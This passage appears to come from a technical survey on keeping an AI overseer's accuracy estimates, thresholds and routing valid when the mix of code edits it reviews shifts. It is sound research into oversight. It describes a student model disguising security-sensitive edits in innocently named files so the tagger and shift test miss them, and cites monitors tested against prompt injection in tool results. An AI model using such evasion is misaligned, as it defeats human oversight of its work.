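Only the first factor, the probability of the type, needs correcting. Suppose the overseer sees a few changed lines that are equally likely to appear in either type of edit, and that such lines are acceptable 95% of the time in a routine edit and 60% of the time in a security-sensitive one. On the calibration mix, the chance that the edit is acceptable is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%. On the new mix, it is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 67%. If the overseer sees enough to determine the verdict regardless of type, the two within-type probabilities are equal and the mix makes no difference.

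### Escalation thresholds

Correcting the probabilities changes how many edits go to a person. Take the tagger with four grades of confidence and a rule that a person reviews any edit with at least a 40% chance of being type B. On the calibration mix, the person reviews edits graded "probably B" (53%) and "clearly B" (91%), which make up 24% of the total. On half-and-half queries, those two grades make up 45%. The corrected chance that a "probably A" edit is type B also rises from 18% to 47%, so the person reviews those edits too, for a total of 64% of queries. This raises the share of security-sensitive changes that are reviewed from 80% to 98%.

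A developer who can have only 45% of cases reviewed must raise the threshold deliberately. Afrin and Shihab show that changing the probabilities without adjusting the threshold can make decisions worse. Their rule accepted a case if the judge's score was at least 0.5. Recalibrating the judges on other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted cases fell from 74% to 37% and the average cost of a decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

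Thresholds can also be wrong before any shift if the model is already miscalibrated, and importance weights do not correct that. On hate speech, Iqbal and colleagues found that the decision model Jev was at least 90% confident on 45.5% of the unshifted test cases, but right on only 67.4% of those. They conclude that, for the models they tested, changed class frequencies matter less than this existing miscalibration.

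### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a guarantee attached. Instead of one answer it returns a set of answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. An edit whose set contains both types is a natural one to send to a person. In its ordinary form the method has three steps:

1. Score each labelled calibration case by how badly the tagger did on it, for instance 1 minus the probability that it gave to the true type.
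2. Find the smallest threshold that at least 95% of the scores don't exceed, counting one extra score of 1, the worst possible, to stand for the new query.
3. For each query, include every type whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the query comes from the same mix as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so it is within the threshold at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the tagger's probabilities are wrong, though bad probabilities make the sets larger.

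With the four grades, the ordinary threshold comes out at 0.53:

| Grade | Score if type A | Score if type B | Ordinary set (threshold 0.53) | Weighted set (threshold 0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly A | 0.01 | 0.99 | A | A |
| Probably A | 0.18 | 0.82 | A | A or B |
| Probably B | 0.53 | 0.47 | A or B | A or B |
| Clearly B | 0.91 | 0.09 | B | B |

These sets contain the true type for 99% of routine edits and 80% of security-sensitive ones. Average coverage is 95.2% on the calibration mix, which meets the guarantee, but only 89.5% when half the edits are security-sensitive.

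Podkopaev and Ramdas repair this by changing the second step. Each calibration score now counts in proportion to the weight of its case's true type. When the developer tests whether type *t* belongs in the set, calibration case *i* gets the share

*w*(*t*ᵢ) / [ Σⱼ *w*(*t*ⱼ) + *w*(*t*) ],

and the extra score of 1 gets the share *w*(*t*) divided by the same total. Only 89.5% of the weighted scores are now at or below 0.53, so the threshold rises to the next score, 0.82. Edits graded "probably A" get both types, and the sets contain the true type for 98.5% of the queries. The overshoot is due to having only four grades. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a score with a random component, which breaks ties and keeps the rate close to the target. The share of queries with both types in the set, and so with a person reading them, rises from 24.5% to 43.5%.

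The guarantee is exact only when the true weights are known. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it only in the limit of unlimited data, and in their test on wine ratings the resulting sets fell slightly short of it. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) restores a guarantee for finite samples by taking the most cautious threshold over a region of plausible weights. Finding that threshold exactly is hard, and the random search used in the experiments can set it too low, in which case the proof doesn't apply. These limitations matter little in the running example, because any share of type B above about 21% leads to the same threshold of 0.82.

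A simpler variant uses no weights. The developer computes a separate threshold for each type from that type's calibration cases, which gives 0.53 for A and 0.82 for B. The resulting sets are the same as the weighted ones here. They contain the true type at least 95% of the time within each type, so the overall rate stays at or above 95% however the mix changes. The drawback is that even on the old mix, the fifth of edits graded "probably A" would go to a person, which the overall 95% target doesn't require. With many types, some would also have too few calibration cases for a useful threshold.

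The guarantee covers how often the *set* contains the right answer, not how often the tagger or overseer is right when it answers alone. Saeed and colleagues let decision models answer only when an unweighted conformal set held a single option, and aimed for at most 10% errors among the answers. The error rate exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests for a small model and in 9 for a larger one. The researchers also used a learned risk score, with thresholds certified for the error rate among answered cases. These thresholds failed in 5 tests for the small model and 3 for the larger one. Always applying the stricter of two such thresholds, one from ordinary data and one from deliberately different data, reduced the failures to 3 and 2. Most of these tests changed more than class frequencies, so they were harder than label shift alone.

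### Retraining with weights

To retrain the overseer for the new mix, the developer minimizes the weighted loss Σᵢ *w*(*t*ᵢ) × loss(case *i*) over the calibration cases. A mistake on a security-sensitive change then counts as much as four mistakes on routine edits. Lipton and colleagues propose this retraining as the last step of their method.

If a model can't avoid making mistakes, weighting the training data changes where it makes them. Afrin and Shihab created this situation by fitting a two-parameter curve to a relationship that no such curve could match, under a strong shift in the inputs. Weighting reduced the Brier score on the new data from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as using the exact weights. It made almost no difference under a mild shift with a more natural relationship.

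Weights on training cases can lose their effect once a large neural network fits every case, because it no longer has to trade mistakes on some cases against mistakes on others. Byrd and Lipton found this loss of effect in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained an image classifier on equal numbers of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of one class to 256 to 1 in favor of the other. The weights changed its predictions strongly at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images it called dogs. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, when each model's prediction was the majority vote of nine runs. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

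Byrd and Lipton draw on an explanation from simpler networks. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, long training moves it toward the position with the widest margin. That position depends on where the nearest cases lie, not on how the cases are weighted. Repeating the rare cases doesn't change it either. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical explanation of why the effect of weights fades in deep models. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margin and the balance between old and new data.

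This is less of a problem for language models. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A developer who stops early will probably see the weights have an effect, but its strength will depend on when training stops. A penalty on large network parameters also restores part of the effect, but how much depends on the size of the penalty, and nobody has a rule for choosing that size for a given set of weights. Dropout, another standard safeguard against overfitting, doesn't help.

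Discarding cases of the common type did change the predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. To get an equal mix, the developer would keep all 200 security-sensitive changes and 200 of the 800 routine edits. That leaves 400 cases, fewer than the effective sample size of 640 under weighting, so discarding suits large calibration sets better than small ones.

The student's training data needs no reweighting, because it consists of the overseer's verdicts on the new queries, which already have the new mix. Giving type B extra weight would amplify labels that are wrong 30% of the time. Balancing the queries similarly hurt students of imbalanced overseers in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

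### A reward model reweighted for new responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested importance weighting on a reward model that oversees a language model. They corrected for a shift in the student's responses, not in the types of situation. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses by the original student. As the student trains to earn higher scores, its responses become unlike the ones in those pairs, and the reward model's scores become unreliable.

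Their method, OCRM, pauses the student's training from time to time and retrains the reward model on the old pairs, with the old labels. The weight of a pair is

[ *π*_new(*a*) × *π*_new(*b*) ] / [ *π*_old(*a*) × *π*_old(*b*) ],

where *π*(*a*) is the probability that the student would write response *a* to the prompt. Nothing here needs estimating, since the developer can read these probabilities off both versions of the student. The formula assumes that the prompts stay the same and that people would still make the same choice between the same two responses, which makes this a covariate shift.

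A larger reward model stood in for human judges. On a summarization task, students with about a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with OCRM and 62.9% with standard training. On a chatbot task, a Qwen model improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

Much of this gain, however, comes from a change in how OCRM penalizes the student. Standard training penalizes the student for moving away from its original version, while OCRM replaces that reference point with a later version at each pause. In a single-run comparison on summarization, standard training won 59.6% of the time, and updating the reference point alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two, so the weighted reward model seems to add one to four points.

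The weights were also very weak, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the raw ratios to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They did this because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its words, so the raw ratios can be enormous, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weights for two types of edit vary much less, since the largest is only four times the smallest.

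### When to hold the weights back

Raising weights to a power reduces noise but adds some bias. Clipping does the same by capping the weights. Capping the type B weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size from 640 to 728, but the reweighted set would be 44% type B instead of 50%. The penalty and the factor λ in Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' method also trade some bias for less noise, by pulling the weights toward 1.

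In the running example, moving the weights halfway to 1 makes the accuracy estimate worse overall. It lowers the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.3, but it puts type B at 35% and the reported accuracy at 86.25%, which is 3.75 points too high. With the worse tagger from the section on matrix inversion, uncertainty in the mix alone adds about 4 points of error, and moving the weights halfway to 1 leaves the total error about the same. Clipping is more useful for a type with ten calibration cases and a weight of 20, where one mislabelled case would count as much as twenty ordinary ones.

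Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after an alarm, which avoids changing the overseer when the mix hasn't changed. A shift small enough for the test to miss regularly, such as a rise in the tag rate from 24% to 27%, makes the reported accuracy only about one point too high. A developer who retrains the overseer using the weights has more reason to wait for the alarm, because a needless retraining can make the overseer worse.

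### A mix that keeps moving

When the mix drifts gradually, the developer has no stable new mix to measure. Lipton and colleagues point out that estimating the current mix from a longer window of recent queries makes the estimate more precise but more out of date. Suppose 100 queries arrive each day and the share of type B rises by one point a day. Ten days of queries give a standard error of 2.2 points, but the estimate lags 4.5 points behind. Five days give a standard error of 3.2 points and a lag of 2 points, which is close to the best balance. A single day gives no lag but a standard error of 7 points.

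Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, update the model itself as the mix moves. In every round they invert the confusion matrix to estimate the current mix from a small unlabelled batch. They then estimate the model's loss as

Σₜ (estimated share of *t*) × (average loss on the labelled cases of type *t*)

and adjust the model slightly to reduce it. The original classifier stays frozen and does all the tagging, so its confusion matrix remains valid while the other model changes. Some estimated shares will be negative in small batches. Bai and colleagues don't clip them, because the errors cancel out over many rounds and clipping would introduce a bias.

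The right size for each adjustment depends on how fast the mix drifts, which nobody knows in advance. Bai and colleagues run several copies of the model with different step sizes and combine them, giving more influence to the copies that do well. Compared with using the best possible model in every round, the average extra loss per round is at most proportional to (*V*/*T*)^(1/3), where *T* is the number of rounds and *V* is the total change in the mix. If the mix drifts eight times more slowly, the bound halves. If it keeps drifting at the same rate, the bound never reaches zero.

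An overseer that changes every round is harder to check, because the 95% and 70% accuracies apply to only one version. The developer would have to measure them again on held-out cases after each substantial update. The developer can avoid this by keeping the overseer fixed and updating only the reported accuracy and the thresholds.

### Getting more type B verdicts right

If an overseer is right on 70% of security-sensitive changes, reweighting past results does not make it better at judging them. Retraining it with weights can shift its mistakes from one type to the other, but the 200 labelled type B cases contain the same flaws however much each case counts.

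The developer could instead send the edits tagged "B" to a better judge, such as a security engineer or a more capable model. Suppose this judge is right on 95% of type A edits and 90% of type B edits, and the overseer's mistakes within each type are unrelated to the tags. For 1,000 queries split evenly between the two types, the options compare as follows.

| Action | Mistakes | Queries for the better judge |
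|---|---|---|
| Correct the reported accuracy only | 175 | 0 |
| Route edits tagged "B" | 95 | 450 |
| Route edits graded "probably A" as well | 77 | 640 |
| Train on more type B labels until the overseer is right on 80% of them | 125 | 0 |

Routing cuts the mistakes nearly in half, and the developer can use the estimated mix to predict how many edits the better judge will have to read. On the old mix, it would have been 240 per thousand. The last 190 referrals in the third row prevent only 18 mistakes, so they are worthwhile only if those mistakes are serious. Routing does not help with security-sensitive changes that the tagger fails to refer.

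More type B labels can improve the overseer, although the 80% in the last row can't be guaranteed in advance. Reserving 500 more labelled type B cases for calibration would also reduce the standard error of the reported accuracy from 1.7 points to 0.9, ignoring uncertainty in the mix.

The quickest way to find such cases is to label queries that the tagger has marked "B". On the new mix, 89% of these are type B, compared with half of all queries. This is reasonable for training, but a sample chosen by the tagger contains none of the type B edits it misses, so the developer can't use it to check whether the tagger still catches 80% of type B edits. The sample would also give a misleading accuracy for the overseer if the edits the tagger misses are the ones the overseer finds hardest.

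## How the estimators fail when the situations themselves change

All the corrections so far assume that edits of each type still look the same and that the overseer still errs on them at the same rate. If either assumption fails, the developer can get a precise but wrong answer without any warning. The table shows three such changes in the running example.

| | Routine edits look different | Security-sensitive edits look routine | The right verdict changes |
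|---|---|---|---|
| True share of type B | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Tagger labels type A as "B" | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| Tagger labels type B as "B" | 80% | 38% | 80% |
| "B" tag rate among the queries | 45% | 24% | 45% |
| Share of type B by matrix inversion | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Overseer right on type B | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy the developer reports | 82.5% | 90% | 82.5% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 82.5% | 72.5% |

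Suppose the software team adopts a new framework, and the tagger starts to label 36% of routine edits "B" instead of 10%. The mix is still 80/20, but the share of edits tagged "B" rises to 45%, as it would for a half-and-half mix, so matrix inversion estimates that 50% of edits are type B. If the overseer handles the new framework as well as the old code, its accuracy is still 90%, but the developer reports 82.5%. The developer also believes that 89% of the edits tagged "B" are security-sensitive, when only 36% are.

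Now suppose the mix is half and half, but the student has moved many security-sensitive changes into files with innocent-sounding names, so the tagger catches only 38% of them. The tag rate is 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.38 = 24%, the same as on the calibration set. The shift test therefore raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate, however many queries there are. If the developer routes changes tagged "B" to a better judge, it receives only 190 of the 500 security-sensitive changes in a thousand queries.

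In the last column, the company bans an old encryption library. Of the 500 security-sensitive changes in a thousand queries, 100 use the library. The overseer still accepts all 100, which was correct before the ban but is now wrong, so it is right on 250 of the 500 instead of 350. The developer therefore overstates the overseer's accuracy over the thousand queries by 10 points, even though its estimate of the mix is exactly right.

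A tag rate can't separate such explanations because it is one number that depends on several unknowns. If the tagger's error rate on routine edits can take any value, a tag rate of 45% is consistent with any share of type B from 0 to 56%.

### What each estimator returns

For matrix inversion, the error in the estimated share of type B is

[ *b* × (change in the tagger's "B" rate on type B) + (1 − *b*) × (change in its "B" rate on type A) ] / 0.70,

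where *b* is the true share. The new framework adds about 26 points to the rate on type A, which gives 0.80 × 0.26 / 0.70, or 30 points too many. The disguised edits take 42 points off the rate on type B, which gives 0.50 × 0.42 / 0.70, or 30 points too few. With the worse tagger from the section on matrix inversion, the denominator is 0.10, so even a two-point rise in the rate on routine edits would add 16 points to the estimate on the old mix.

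The confidence interval measures only sampling noise, so it doesn't widen to reflect any of this. With 1,000 queries, it still runs from about 46% to 54% under the new framework. EM on hard tags gives the same estimate as inversion. LEIP, the 2026 method that updates the mix one case at a time, has the same problem, since Zhang and colleagues also assume that cases within each class keep the same distribution.

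Finer probabilities can reveal the problem, though EM doesn't flag it automatically. Suppose the tagger grades most of the new-looking routine edits "probably B", so that the four grades, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", cover 50%, 14%, 35% and 1% of type A. EM then estimates the share of type B at 43%, while inversion gives 50%. If 43% were correct, about 18% of the queries should be graded "clearly B", but only 9% are. However, if the new-looking edits spread over the grades as 44%, 19%, 21% and 16%, the totals match a half-and-half mix perfectly, and EM returns 50% with an excellent fit.

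Kernel and feature matching also return a mix whether or not the situations themselves have changed, but they leave a distance between the predicted and observed feature averages. This distance is large only if the change affects the averages of the chosen features.

### LLM judges whose errors depend on the model they judge

The same failure occurs when the label is the correct verdict and the overseer takes the tagger's place. Fiedler studied reusing a judge's error rates, measured on one model's answers, to correct its verdicts on another model's. This saves labels, and Lee and colleagues' correction allows it as long as the error rates don't depend on the model.

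Fiedler ran simulations in which the second model's true accuracy was five points higher than the first's. The judge's Youden's index was held at 0.3 for the first model and raised for the second. The bias of the shared correction grew with the difference between the indices. At a difference of 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the truth less often. Another set of simulations held the difference at 0.05 and varied the judge's quality. Even with this small difference, the intervals missed the truth too often at moderate quality, and more often at low quality.

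The estimates were much further off in a test on real answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

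| Estimate | Labelled answers | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | all | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | none | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with shared error rates | Qwen's only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate error rates | both models', twice as many in total | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
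| PPI++ | both models', same total as shared | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction has the wrong sign, with an interval that excludes zero, and is much worse than no correction. This happens because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. With Qwen's rates, the formula counts Gemma 3's rejected good answers as bad. Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers, which the formula converts to an accuracy of (0.699 − 0.605)/0.383, or about 24%. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because any acceptance rate between 60.5% and 98.8% gives an accuracy between 0% and 100%.

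PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. With labels from both models, it got the sign right but overstated the lead, and one of the two intervals in the table excludes the true value. It can't fix the shortcut, because Fiedler proves that with shared labels it becomes the same correction. The difference in acceptance rates between two models equals their difference in accuracy multiplied by the judge's index. Sharing the error rates therefore requires dividing by that index, which magnifies every mismatch when the index is low.

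Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, the judge's index on each model and the difference between the two indices. In biology both gave a clear warning. In mathematics, where the models were only 0.3 points apart, the interval for the difference in indices included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. Fiedler therefore calls the diagnostics warning signals, not acceptance criteria.

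In engineering, the index hid a real difference. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma 3's bad answers and 80% of Qwen's, and it accepted a slightly larger share of Gemma 3's good answers. These differences partly cancel in the index, and the interval for the gap between the two indices included zero. But they add up in the estimated accuracy, because both make Gemma 3 look better. The shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. A developer should therefore compare the two error rates separately.

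Each new version of the student is another model for a weak overseer to judge. Labels from the previous version correspond to Qwen's labels, and comparing two versions to see whether the student has improved is the same kind of comparison that went wrong.

### Benchmarks that break the assumption on purpose

The damage from a violation depends on its size relative to the real change in the mix. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured this with Amazon reviews of books and electronics. After training on 5,000 reviews, the estimators had to estimate the share of positive reviews in batches of 500. Changing the balance of books and electronics alters how positive and negative reviews look, much as swapping login changes for encryption changes alters type B. The table gives the average error in percentage points for training sets that were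 half positive.

| Method | Share rises to 75%, same balance of products | Share rises to 75%, balance moves by half | Share stays at 50%, electronics replaced by books | Share rises to 75%, electronics replaced by books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the tags | 6.8 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| Averaging the probabilities | 9.8 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| Inversion, hard tags | 1.9 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
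| Inversion, probabilities | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| DyS (matching histograms) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 18.8 |
| EM | 1.5 | 3.1 | 20.0 | 23.6 |

When the balance of products shifts by 50 percentage points, for example from 20% books to 70%, the corrections still have about a third of the error of counting. When books replace electronics entirely and the share of positive reviews stays the same, EM goes from best to worst and estimates a 20-point change that never happened. Averaging the tagger's probabilities without any correction does best there, because it doesn't adjust for a new mix when the inputs change. But it has the largest error in the first two columns, so it isn't a safe default either.

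González and colleagues also changed only the number of positive book reviews. The corrections became less accurate, while counting became more accurate. Their classifier had seen more positive reviews of books than of electronics and was better at recognizing the book reviews. When positive reviews became rare, most of those left were about electronics, and the classifier missed more of them, which offset its usual overcounting. The improvement in counting was luck, and González and colleagues warn against crediting the method for it. They add that there is no general way to identify which type of shift has occurred.

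Their last experiment resembles the ban on the encryption library. They kept the reviews the same and changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive. With equal numbers of reviews at each rating, 80% are positive if two stars are enough and 20% if only five stars count. A perfect estimator trained on the two-star definition would still estimate 80% after the change to five. Every method's error grew as the definitions differed more. Damke and Hüllermeier give the similar example of news articles, which count as local or world news depending on where the reader lives.

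Results from a larger benchmark are more encouraging about mild violations of label shift. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) contains 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 collections of images, text and tables. The cases within each class changed in natural ways, for instance because they came from another hospital or year, and the researchers also varied the class shares. They then estimated the new shares as if label shift held and reweighted the classifiers accordingly. Reweighting helped substantially when the shares changed severely. When they changed little or not at all, it usually made no difference but slightly hurt three of the training methods tested on images.

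The error formula explains this pattern. Suppose the tagger's "B" rate on routine edits rises from 10% to 14%. On half-and-half queries, inversion's estimate is then about 3 points too high, while assuming the old mix would give an estimate 30 points too low. If the mix hasn't changed, the same rise makes inversion estimate a shift of nearly 5 points that didn't happen, and keeping the old mix would have been more accurate.

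But the benchmark doesn't show how much change within a class the estimators can tolerate in general. Their success depended on the nature of the change, and the researchers list explaining this mathematically as an open problem. Their example of a mixed change is COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. A student that takes on a new project could likewise change the mix of edits and their style at the same time.

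More recent results confirm that EM is fragile. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, trained language models to classify reviews from one website, mixed in reviews from another, and tested how well various methods recalibrated the models' probabilities. Every version of EM did worse than the better methods, and EM became very unstable after one recalibration method designed for covariate shift. Four specialized recalibration methods all ranked below Platt scaling, a standard method that ignores the shift, although all four did markedly better than it on other data where only the class shares changed.

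Moreo also proves that estimating the class shares, calibrating the probabilities and predicting a classifier's accuracy are equivalent, in that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. So a developer can't avoid the difficulty by estimating the overseer's accuracy directly from unlabelled queries instead of estimating the mix first.

### Error rates and weak labels that don't carry over

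Monitors for AI agents can lose their calibration in the same way. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations while it worked as an agent. In one test, text meant to hijack the agent was planted in its tool results. Gao set the alarm thresholds to allow false alarms on at most 10% of tasks, counting a task if any safe attempt among ten set off the alarm. On new tasks, the rates for two monitors were 18.7% and 20.0%. The test doesn't show whether the mix of tasks or the tasks themselves had changed. Gao points out that more calibration data can make a threshold more certain but can't guarantee that the calibration cases resemble those in deployment.

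The relationship between cases and weak labels can change too. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this supervision drift and look for it in experiments that used a CRISPR tool to suppress genes in human cells. Nobody had directly measured how well the suppression worked, so the researchers computed a weak label from the change in gene activity between day 2 and day 7. They trained models to predict this label from the activity on a single day.

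A linear model trained and tested on day 2 explained 36% of the variation in the labels, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with them. Training on a different cell line lowered the correlation only to 0.40. When the model was trained on day 2 and tested on day 7, the correlation was 0.01, and the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. More flexible models also failed on day 7.

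The study's design may explain part of this collapse. The label is the day 7 response minus the day 2 response, so high activity on day 2 tends to lower it and high activity on day 7 tends to raise it. A model trained on one day's data would then do badly on the other's even if the biology were stable. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often supervision drifts, though it illustrates how good results in one setting can hide a failure in another.

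Shoeibi and colleagues suggest checking for warning signs by comparing how strongly each feature is associated with the weak labels in the old and new settings, which requires no correct labels. These associations were fairly stable across cell lines but changed sharply over time. For code review, a developer could compare how the overseer's verdicts relate to features such as length or file type. If a human reviewer gets tired and starts to approve long edits without reading them, the comparison could show it. A frozen model gives the same verdict on the same input, so its associations change only if the edits change.

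### The mismatch left after reweighting

Lipton and colleagues propose a direct check on the label shift assumption. After estimating the weights, the developer applies them to the labelled calibration cases and measures the squared distance between the reweighted average features and the average features of the queries. This leftover mismatch is the same quantity that kernel matching minimizes. If only the mix has changed, the mismatch should be no larger than sampling noise and error in the weights would produce.

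In the example from the section on kernel matching, mentions of a password or key and functions changed average (0.2, 1.0) for type A and (0.7, 2.0) for type B. Suppose the queries average (0.45, 2.2). The password feature suggests that half the queries are type B, but no mix of the two types can average more than 2.0 functions. The best-fitting valid share is 100%, which leaves a mismatch of

(0.45 − 0.7)² + (2.2 − 2.0)² = 0.1025.

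Allowing impossible shares barely lowers the minimum, to 0.098 at a share of 106%. If the number of functions has a variance of 1 within each type, sampling noise would typically contribute less than 0.01 with 1,000 queries and 200 type B calibration cases. The developer can therefore reject the estimate of 100%.

The mismatch doesn't show the true mix. The queries would have these averages if the mix were half and half and both kinds of edit changed 0.7 more functions on average than before. The averages would be the same if the mix were still 80/20 but routine edits had changed, so that 39% of them mentioned a password and they changed 2.25 functions on average.

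A small mismatch doesn't prove the estimate right either. If the mix were 80/20 and routine edits instead moved to 39% and about 1.4 functions, the queries would average (0.45, 1.5). A half-and-half mix of the original types would fit those averages exactly, because the routine edits have moved straight toward the average type B edit. Using more features makes such a coincidence less likely, but it also adds noise and picks up harmless changes, such as a new formatting style.

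The features must also include information the estimator didn't use. With two types and hard tags, matrix inversion has one equation and one unknown, so the reweighted tag rate always equals the observed rate. Checking the fit on the tags alone would reveal a problem only if the estimated share fell outside 0 to 100%. To set a threshold, the developer can draw artificial batches from the calibration set at the estimated mix and see how large the mismatch gets by chance.

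### Disagreement between estimators

Two estimates that rely on different evidence can also reveal a change within a type. When the student hides its security-sensitive changes in innocently named files, the tagger's estimate stays at 20%. If those changes still mention passwords and keys as often as before, the password feature averages 0.45, which gives an estimate of 50%. With 1,000 queries, the gap between the two estimates is far too large to be chance.

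The comparison doesn't show which estimate is right. If the mix were unchanged but routine edits had begun to mention passwords more often, the tag rate would also be 24% and the password feature 0.45. A person would have to read some of the edits to find out. Running several estimators on the same tagger gives less protection. A change in the tagger's error rates affects all of them, so the median of five estimates can be as wrong as any single one.

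The developer can get some advance warning by splitting the labelled calibration cases by code repository, programming language or the version of the student that wrote them, and measuring the tagger's and the overseer's error rates in each group. If the overseer is right on 85% of type B edits in one repository and 55% in another, the average of 70% is unlikely to hold in a third. If the rates are similar in every group, the developer has a better reason to reuse them, but they could still differ in the new context.

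This check requires labels in every group. With 50 type B cases per repository, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a ten-point difference could easily be noise. Fiedler makes the same point about shared error rates, which save no labels until someone has labelled enough answers from each model to show that sharing is safe.

### Why a changed verdict leaves no trace

The ban on the encryption library doesn't change how the code edits look, so the tagger gives them the same tags and probabilities, and a frozen overseer gives the same verdicts. The average features are also unchanged, so the leftover mismatch is no larger than chance and the estimators agree on 50%. Any calculation on the unlabelled queries therefore gives the same result whether the overseer is right on 70% or 50% of type B edits.

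Having the overseer judge the old calibration cases again wouldn't help, because their labels also predate the ban. It would help if the overseer itself had changed, for example because a human reviewer got tired or a provider updated a hosted model. The developer could then mix old cases with known answers into the queue and check whether the overseer still gets them right. A second judge that knew about the ban would disagree with the overseer on the 100 affected edits, but the developer would then be using its verdicts as new labels.

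A rise in a human overseer's acceptance rate is an ambiguous clue. A tired reviewer may approve more, but the rate would also rise if the student's work had improved.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prediction sets that must contain the right answer often enough within each class. If the shift can take any form, a sample of labelled target cases can certify the thresholds that each class needs, but unlabelled inputs can only describe how the features have changed. For the overseer, this means somebody has to find the right verdict on some of the new security-sensitive changes, which is hard in the same cases where the overseer is weak.

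## Corrections that assume less: unrecorded situations, partial changes and a few new labels

Every correction so far needs calibration cases labelled with their situation type. But often the labels give only the correct verdict, because nobody thought to record what kind of edit each case involved.

### Situation types nobody recorded

Suppose the calibration set in the running example has verdicts but no types, and that 90% of routine edits and 50% of security-sensitive changes are acceptable. As in the section on kernel matching, 20% of routine edits and 70% of security-sensitive changes mention a password or key. Within each type, whether a change is acceptable is unrelated to whether it mentions a password or key. The mix then moves from 80/20 to 50/50, and nothing else changes.

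| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Share acceptable, among edits that mention a password | 71% | 59% |
| Share mentioning a password, among acceptable edits | 26% | 38% |

Under covariate shift the first row would stay the same, and under label shift in the verdicts the second row would. Both rows change, because the hidden type affects both the edit and its verdict. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) calls this a latent subgroup shift. Its example is two hospitals whose patients differ in ways the records don't show, such as income. The paper shows that corrections for covariate shift and label shift both leave an error here, however much data there is.

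If the calibration set recorded the types, the developer could reweight them and correct the estimated chance that an edit is acceptable, as in the section on reweighting. Without recorded types, the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needs two extra facts about each calibration case, neither of which is needed for the queries.

- A **proxy** is a noisy sign of the hidden type that has no other connection to the case. The region where a patient lives hints at income. For code, it could be the team that requested the edit.
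- A **concept** is a summary that carries all of the input's influence on the label within a type. In a hospital, it could be a physician's note on the presence and spread of infection. For code, it could be a reviewer's note on what the edit does.

Among edits with the same note and the same hidden type, these assumptions make three facts unrelated: whether the edit mentions a password, which team requested it and whether it is acceptable. Any association between these facts across all edits with that note must therefore come from the hidden types, and its pattern reveals what the types are like.

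To see this in numbers, suppose all the edits have the same note, and the security team requests 10% of routine edits and 80% of security-sensitive ones. The developer sees only the pooled shares:

| | All edits | Requested by the security team | Mention a password | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the calibration set | 100% | 24% | 30% | 12.8% |
| Share that is also acceptable | 82% | 15.2% | 21.4% | 7.04% |

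Arrange the first row as a two-by-two matrix **A** and the second row as a matrix **B**:

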